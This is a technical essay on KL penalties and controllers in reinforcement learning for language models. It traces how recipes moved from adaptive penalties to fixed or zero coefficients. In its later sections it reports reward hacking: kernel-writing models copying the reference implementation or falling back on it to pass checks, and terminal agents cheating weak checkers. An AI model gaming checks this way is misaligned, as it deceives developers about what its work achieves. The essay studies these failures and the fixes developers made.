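Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs. The policy stayed close to the original model because it learned from its own samples, which that model was already fairly likely to produce. Their results support keeping the KL small but don't show that a controller is necessary.

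A penalty can still help against reward hacking by limiting how far a policy moves from the reference model. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) replaced PPO with repeated supervised training on the highest-scoring of several responses, plus a KL penalty. In its experiments, the penalty lowered reward somewhat but greatly reduced reward hacking, as measured by the similarity of the model's outputs. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding, since a penalty can stop a policy before its quality falls without improving the quality available at a given KL.

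### Regulating something closer to quality

A controller could instead regulate the uncertainty of the reward model. Researchers usually measure this by training several reward models and comparing their scores. Suppose five models score one response between 2.9 and 3.1, and score another 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8. Both responses average 3, but subtracting one standard deviation leaves the first at about 2.9 and the second at 0.4. Unlike β, which is the same for all responses, this penalty applies almost entirely to the response with the more uncertain score.

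*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports this approach, using a gold reward model as Gao and colleagues did. A later study by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share. If the human labellers consistently preferred confident answers, five reward models trained on their judgements would probably all overrate confidence. The method also requires scoring every response with several models.

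With right-or-wrong rewards, a developer could instead target a success rate, using the formulas Dymetman gives for β. The checker already measures the success rate, but the developer would also need to measure diversity, which can collapse while the success rate rises.

Held-out quality is the most direct quantity to regulate. Measuring it requires fresh human ratings, or a judge that plays no part in training, at regular intervals. A developer needs about 5,000 comparisons per checkpoint to distinguish a win rate of 52% from one of 50% by two standard errors. Quality also changes little near its peak, where the developer most needs an accurate measurement.

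An ordinary integral controller would also be unsuitable, because quality rises and then falls as the KL grows. A controller that lowered β whenever quality was below target would improve quality before the peak, but past the peak it would make quality worse by letting the policy move further from the reference. The developer would have to try slightly higher and lower KL targets, compare the results, and move towards the better one. Moskovitz and colleagues' search for thresholds during a single run works in a similar way.

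## What published training recipes use

Lambert describes a shift from adaptive KL penalties to a small fixed β, and in many recipes for reasoning models to no KL penalty. The evidence comes from papers, configuration files and library code, which show what developers chose but seldom why. Developers also borrow settings from one another, so several recipes with the same β may reflect a single decision. The companies behind the leading closed models publish few training details, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them use a controller.

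### From a controller to a constant

Ziegler and colleagues, who introduced the adaptive controller, used it for their style tasks but kept β constant for summarisation. OpenAI also used a constant β for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.02 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. RLHF had made the model worse on some public language benchmarks, and they tried to fix this by raising β. Even at 2.0, a hundred times the default, the regressions remained and the reward fell considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked better.

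*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) used still smaller constants, setting β to 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models. Meta normalised the reward model's scores before applying the penalty, partly to balance the two. Normalisation partly replaces a controller because it makes a given β transferable between reward models.

These coefficients are far too small to hold the KL at the targets that Ziegler and colleagues used. In the Gaussian model, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 6 nats per sequence requires a β of 0.29. At Llama 2's 0.01, the optimum would be at 5,000 nats, or about 17 nats per token for a 300-token answer, and no usable language model is that far from its reference. After a few hundred updates, a policy is still far from this optimum, so the learning rate and the length of the run largely determine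 the final KL. The penalty still has some effect, since at β = 0.01 a response with a log-ratio of 30 loses 0.3 standard deviations of reward. But the developer is running the loop open and controls the KL mainly by deciding when to stop.

### What the libraries offer

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, once included Ziegler and colleagues' controller. Lambert points to the controller's class in version 0.11.4 and notes that the developers deleted it in a later rewrite. Open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's library, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

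Some libraries still include adaptive controllers. PyTorch and OpenDILab both document a controller class for total drift, and RLlib has one for the KL of each policy update. The rule is only a few lines long, so developers can also write it themselves. Its deletion from TRL matters mainly as a sign of demand, and because many developers start from a library's defaults.

### Kevin and the cost of a small penalty

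Reasons are easier to find in recipes that removed the KL penalty. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. An automatic checker gave each correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speed relative to a standard PyTorch implementation. The model could use the checker's feedback to revise its kernel over four turns.

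Long training made QwQ-32B produce repetitive nonsense. The first sign was a change in how it began its reasoning. It had always opened with "Okay," but after about 40 steps it started to use odd variants such as "Okay Amigos". The share of these openings rose from around step 48, and the nonsense appeared about 15 steps later.

Baronio and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 to keep the model from producing nonsense. The penalty slowed learning without making training more stable, and the reward levelled off in the run with β = 0.001. They delayed the nonsense until about step 100 by no longer dividing each response's loss by its own length and by capping the size of the gradient at 0.05.

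The plateau is weak evidence on its own, because reward also levelled off after about 50 steps in Kevin's single-turn training, where β was zero. A β of 0.001 is also not necessarily a weak penalty for responses as long as Kevin's, which could be 16,384 tokens. At the same KL per token, a β of 0.001 on a 10,000-token response subtracts as much from the reward as a β of 0.1 on a 100-token response.

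A KL controller might also have missed the warning. Suppose the reference model uses an unusual opening in one of every million responses and the policy uses it in 20% of its responses. That change requires about 2.3 nats of KL per sequence, or 0.0002 nats per token over 10,000 tokens, which is too small to see on a chart of per-token KL. Counting the unusual openings was a much more sensitive test.

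### Terminal agents, GLM-5 and Kimi K3

In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with models that work in a computer terminal. Their main run trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model for 500 steps, with up to 64 tool calls per task. Runs often collapsed after step 300. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, and they set β to zero.

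That decision is easier to understand because they tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one as the final model. A collapse at step 400 does little harm if the checkpoint from step 300 is good, whereas a penalty that slows learning makes every checkpoint before the collapse worse. A developer who had to deploy the last checkpoint, or who kept training a model already in use, might choose differently. Ivison and colleagues give no value for the small penalty when they describe the trade-off, so it is hard to judge whether a still smaller one would have avoided the slowdown in learning.

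*GLM-5* (2026) confirms that its developers removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The statement is about the stage that trains reasoning in mathematics, science, code and tool use with right-or-wrong rewards. The case for a penalty is stronger in a later stage for general conversation, which uses learned reward models as well as rules. Lambert makes the broader claim that GLM-5 removes the penalty outright.

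Lambert also reports that Moonshot AI uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy in its recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3. This claim is second-hand, so it carries less weight than the statement in *GLM-5*. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of which are active for each token.

| Recipe | Source of the reward | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | Reward model | Adaptive, with targets of 6 and 10 nats per sequence |
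| InstructGPT | Reward model | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 | Reward model | 0.01 or 0.005, depending on model size |
| Baronio and colleagues | Automatic checker | 0, after trying 0.001 and 0.01 |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | Judge models and automatic checks | No penalty |
| Ivison and colleagues | Automatic checker | 0, after trying a small penalty |
| *Kimi K3* | Several kinds | No penalty, according to Lambert |

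These choices are not fully independent. Baronio and colleagues took β = 0 from one earlier project and the test value of 0.001 from another. They use the same clipping limits as the GLM-5 developers, 0.2 below and 0.28 above. Lambert co-wrote *TMAX*, whose training code extends open-instruct.

### Limits on distance from the sampling policy

Removing the reference penalty does not remove the instability caused by outdated samples and mismatches between the generation and training programs. Ivison and colleagues allowed samples up to four steps old. They found that computing the model's output layer at 32-bit precision greatly reduced the largest mismatches for Qwen 3.5.

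A more severe fault in GLM-5's training made performance fall sharply within a few steps. The model selects 2,048 earlier positions to attend to at each token, and a fast selection routine didn't always return the same ones. A slower routine that always made the same selection solved the problem. Raising β would have been the wrong remedy for either fault, because both create a gap between two versions of the current policy, while β acts on the distance from the original model.

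Developers now limit that gap directly, by ignoring tokens on which the two versions disagree too much. *GLM-5* uses a method called IcePop. For each sampled token it calculates

ρ = probability in the training program / probability in the generating program

with the same weights in both. If ρ is between 1/2 and 2, the token's contribution to the update is multiplied by ρ. Otherwise the token contributes nothing. *GLM-5* uses the letter β for the upper limit of 2, so a reader comparing recipes could easily mistake it for a very large KL coefficient.

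Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Ivison and colleagues used, measures the disagreement differently. Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Ivison and colleagues used a version that treats each position as a choice between the sampled token and everything else. The total variation distance between the two policies is then

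|π(token) − μ(token)|

where π is the policy being trained and μ is the one that generated the text. Their limit was 0.1. The next table compares this with a limit on the ratio, such as PPO's usual clip, here with the bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 that Kevin and GLM-5 share.

| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | Ratio limit, 0.8 to 1.28 | DPPO limit, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
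| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3.0 | 0.002 | Exceeded | Not exceeded |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.12 | Not exceeded | Exceeded |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Not exceeded | Exceeded |

A ratio limit tightly restricts changes to rare tokens, whose probabilities can triple with almost no effect on the policy's behaviour, but allows larger probability shifts in common ones. Numerical errors also produce extreme ratios most often on rare tokens. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, DPPO seemed to reduce the extent of collapse compared with GRPO, and training was more stable with groups of 32 responses than with groups of 8, but neither change eliminated the collapses.

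Limits of this kind do not control total drift. Suppose each update moves the policy by a KL of 0.00001 nats per token. If 500 updates all push in the same direction, the distance grows 500-fold and the KL, which is roughly quadratic in distance, grows 250,000-fold, to 2.5 nats per token. If the directions are random, the KL reaches only 0.005. Both cases satisfy the same limit on each step, and measuring the steps' sizes cannot distinguish them. Developers still need a reference model to measure total drift, at least occasionally.

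Lambert advises watching the KL during training because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. Using the KL as an alarm requires less precision than controlling it, and the developer doesn't have to choose a target in advance.

### Resetting the reference

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but updates the reference model during training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps on tasks with checkable answers. They found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference, leaving little room for further learning. They therefore occasionally replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and reset the optimiser's running averages.

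ProRL uses a KL penalty despite the general move to β = 0. Its starting model could already reason coherently, and ProRL found that the penalty helped keep training stable and the output varied. Other developers had argued that a model learning long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point, but ProRL argues that this mostly applies to base models without earlier fine-tuning.

Resetting the reference model limits drift within each period but not total drift. In the Gaussian model, a policy that moves in the same direction for four periods, ending each one 6 nats per sequence from that period's reference, finishes 96 nats from the original model, because KL grows with the square of distance and four times the distance gives sixteen times the KL. A moving-average reference permits the same kind of drift continuously, whereas resets let the developer evaluate the model between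 periods before permitting more.

Resets work poorly with an adaptive β. The measured KL falls to zero at each reset, so the overshoot from a cold start could recur every time unless the controller kept β fixed for a while.

The ProRL researchers reset the reference policy when validation results stagnated or got worse. This is a slow feedback loop in which people act as the controller, using measured performance instead of a KL target.

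### Why adaptive coefficients became rare

According to Lambert, the KL penalty plays a smaller role because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero for Dr. GRPO for similar reasons.

Real checkers are less reliable than this suggests. Baronio and colleagues saw smaller models copy the PyTorch implementation they were meant to replace, or wrap a broken kernel in code that fell back on that implementation. Even QwQ-32B sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the computationally demanding one unchanged. Group normalisation made this worse. If only one response in a group of 16 receives a reward, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, however small the reward, so training strongly reinforces cheating responses when they are the only ones that pass.

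The terminal tasks also had weaknesses. Ivison and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to review all 14,601 of their original tasks. It judged that 76.4% had a checker too weak to verify the whole task, another 10.9% leaked the answer, and 7.7% had no problems. The model's judgements may be wrong, and a weak checker doesn't prove that the policy exploited it. A light manual check of the trained 9-billion-parameter model on a separate benchmark found two clear cases of cheating, both of which scored zero.

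Both teams responded by improving the checks. Baronio and colleagues gave no reward to any kernel that contained the forbidden PyTorch functions, and Ivison and colleagues repaired 12,440 tasks and discarded 1,036. A KL penalty would have been a poor substitute, because increasing a trick's frequency from one response in a thousand to one in two requires a KL divergence of only 2.76 nats per sequence. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that is less than 0.003 points of reward. So verifiable rewards may need less KL control partly because developers can inspect and correct a checker, which is much harder with a learned reward model.

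InstructGPT and Llama 2 used fixed KL coefficients with learned reward models. Verifiable rewards can help explain why developers later set β to zero, but not why they had already stopped adapting it.

Ease of tuning explains the earlier change better, although none of these recipes states it as the reason. A fixed penalty has one setting, whereas Ziegler and colleagues' rule needs a starting β, a target, and a gain or horizon, and depends on an accurate KL measurement. The adaptive rule may also bring little benefit to a developer who trains one model and picks the best checkpoint, since gold reward changes little near its peak.

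Dropping the penalty entirely also saves memory and compute, because the training system no longer has to store the reference model and run it on every sampled response. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. The GLM-5 developers mention a related saving when training agents. They compare the policy directly with the probabilities recorded during sampling, so they don't need to keep older checkpoints.

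Researchers still use adaptive KL controllers when they need to compare models, which a production team with only one run to finish does not need to do. Ziegler et al. used one for this purpose in 2019, as did Hollinsworth et al. and Zhou in 2026.

In the experiments that led developers to abandon the penalty, Baronio and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues found that a small penalty reduced reward during training. A penalised policy usually has a lower KL at any given step, so the penalty may only have slowed learning. They would have to compare rewards at equal KL, or train the penalised model for longer, to find out whether the penalty also limits what a policy can learn.
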